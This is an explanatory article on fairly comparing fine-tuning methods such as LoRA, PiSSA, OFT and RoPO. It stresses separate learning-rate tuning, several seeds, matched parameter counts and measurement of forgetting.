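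The best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves around the starting point. If the loss is (a/2)t², where t is a single weight and a is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η changes t to (1 − ηa)t. With a = 1 and η = 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With a = 10 and the same η, each step multiplies t by −4, so training diverges. In general, it diverges when η > 2/a. Lee and colleagues measured the largest curvature at the start of training and found it about ten times as high for PiSSA as for LoRA. PiSSA's best learning rate on the same model was about a tenth of LoRA's.

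He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 LoRA variants on language and image tasks. The learning rate affected results more than any other setting, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

Neither result settles whether OFT is better than LoRA. Lee and colleagues tested ten methods, none of which was orthogonal finetuning. They left out BOFT because its number of factors and block size would have made the hyperparameter search much larger. They measured only how well the models learned the new task, and they acknowledge that some variants may be worth using for other reasons, such as less forgetting. MiLoRA, for instance, might learn the new task no better than LoRA but forget less.

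PEFT-Arena measured forgetting, but it used the same learning rate for PiSSA and LoRA. This probably trained PiSSA much more aggressively, which may explain part of its heavy forgetting. The choice of learning rates also affects the comparison with full fine-tuning. In tests on 14 models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. PEFT-Arena set LoRA's rate at only four times that of full fine-tuning, so the rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning or too low for LoRA.

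Wu and colleagues say they tuned the learning rates in their comparisons, but they list the chosen rates only for PSOFT. Readers therefore can't check whether the other methods were tuned as thoroughly.

### Tuning changes forgetting too

According to Joshi and colleagues, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Jiacheng Lin, Zhongruo Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that smaller learning rates can reduce the loss of general ability while keeping similar performance on the new task.

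Joshi and colleagues applied the same idea to published comparisons of SFT with on-policy methods. They repeated an experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer MMLU questions, the one in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from SFT. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO's MMLU score with essentially no loss on other tests, averaged over three runs. This weakens the earlier evidence that SFT causes more forgetting because it trains on answers the model didn't generate.

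The other competing method was self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The model writes its own answer and is trained to match the probabilities from a slowly updated copy of itself, which is also given the example answer. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings in the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached 64.3% on tool use, but the model forgot much of the science. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the SFT model learned both tasks and kept its science knowledge and general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did.

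However, SDFT was less sensitive to the choice of settings. This helps a developer who can do only one or two training runs, but a comparison of best results would not show it. A good evaluation shows how each method performs across the whole range of settings as well as at its best.

Some researchers now test competing methods at several learning rates. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SDFT at five or six learning rates, from 0.00002 to 0.0003, with a single run of the paper's own method, which gives SDFT several chances to outperform it. To support a claim about retention, the range must also include low enough rates, because a rate slightly too low for the best target score may cause much less forgetting.

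### What a fair test would include

To test fairly whether a rotation such as OFT or RoPO preserves more than LoRA for the same number of parameters, researchers would start by tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The range would need to be wide enough that the best value is not at either end. Lee and colleagues found the batch size less important, so it can stay at a small or moderate value at first. Thinking Machines' results also favour smaller batches, because large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever LoRA's rank.

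Researchers should then compare the methods at the same performance on the target task. Suppose three LoRA runs gain 6, 9 and 10 points on a new task and lose 1, 3 and 8 points on older ones, while two OFT runs gain 8 and 10 points and lose 2 and 5. At a gain of 10, OFT loses 3 points fewer than LoRA. At a gain of 8, interpolating between the first two LoRA runs gives a loss of 2.3 points, close to OFT's 2. A comparison at one setting could produce either result, but comparing the methods across settings shows that, in this example, OFT has a clear advantage only when the model has to learn more of the new task.

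The LoRA baseline should have the same number of independent parameters as the method being tested, and the researchers should report how many of those parameters are in each type of matrix. For RoPO on Llama-3-8B, that means LoRA at ranks 1 and 2, with and without trainable lengths. The test should also include a version of RoPO that trains only the lengths. Running larger LoRA adapters would show whether a low parameter count helps retention or merely limits learning.

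Tests should also include a KL penalty, tuned over several strengths, because it may preserve older abilities without constraining the weights. In SFT, researchers can add the penalty to both full fine-tuning and LoRA. DPO already contains a KL penalty, so they can vary its strength, β, for every method. If the penalty uses extra prompts, those prompts should also be available for training with the other methods.

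Each result also needs several runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of √(2/n) points. With three runs each, that is 0.8 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference. Eight runs each reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. In the Gemma experiment, LoRA's and PiSSA's best scores had standard deviations of about 0.8 over three runs, so the difference of 0.2 between them is negligible.

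Choosing the best of many runs exaggerates its score, because which run scores highest depends partly on luck. Researchers should therefore choose settings on validation questions, repeat the chosen setting with new seeds and report the scores on separate questions. Joshi and colleagues split most of their benchmarks into validation and test questions, for older abilities as well as new tasks.

Testing five methods at six learning rates with eight seeds each would take 240 runs. Researchers can reduce this to 70 by searching with one seed and then running only the best setting of each method with eight new seeds. They would need to repeat a few more settings to draw a whole curve. Joshi and colleagues also found that a small sample of the older tests was enough to choose settings nearly as well as the full set, so each run needs less evaluation.

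Retention scores should cover written answers and refusals as well as multiple-choice questions. Researchers should also report peak memory, the time to reach the chosen target, the size of everything needed to load the finished model, and the number of runs spent on tuning. Every method should use the same hardware, numerical precision, batch size and text length, since activation memory depends on the last three.

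The most informative test of RoPO would be a comparison with LoRA at rank 1 or 2 with trainable lengths. If LoRA matched RoPO's win rate and retention after equal tuning, the rotation would be unnecessary for achieving them. If LoRA reached the same win rate but caused more forgetting in repeated runs, that would be much stronger evidence for preserving the angles between neurons than a count of 688,000 parameters is.
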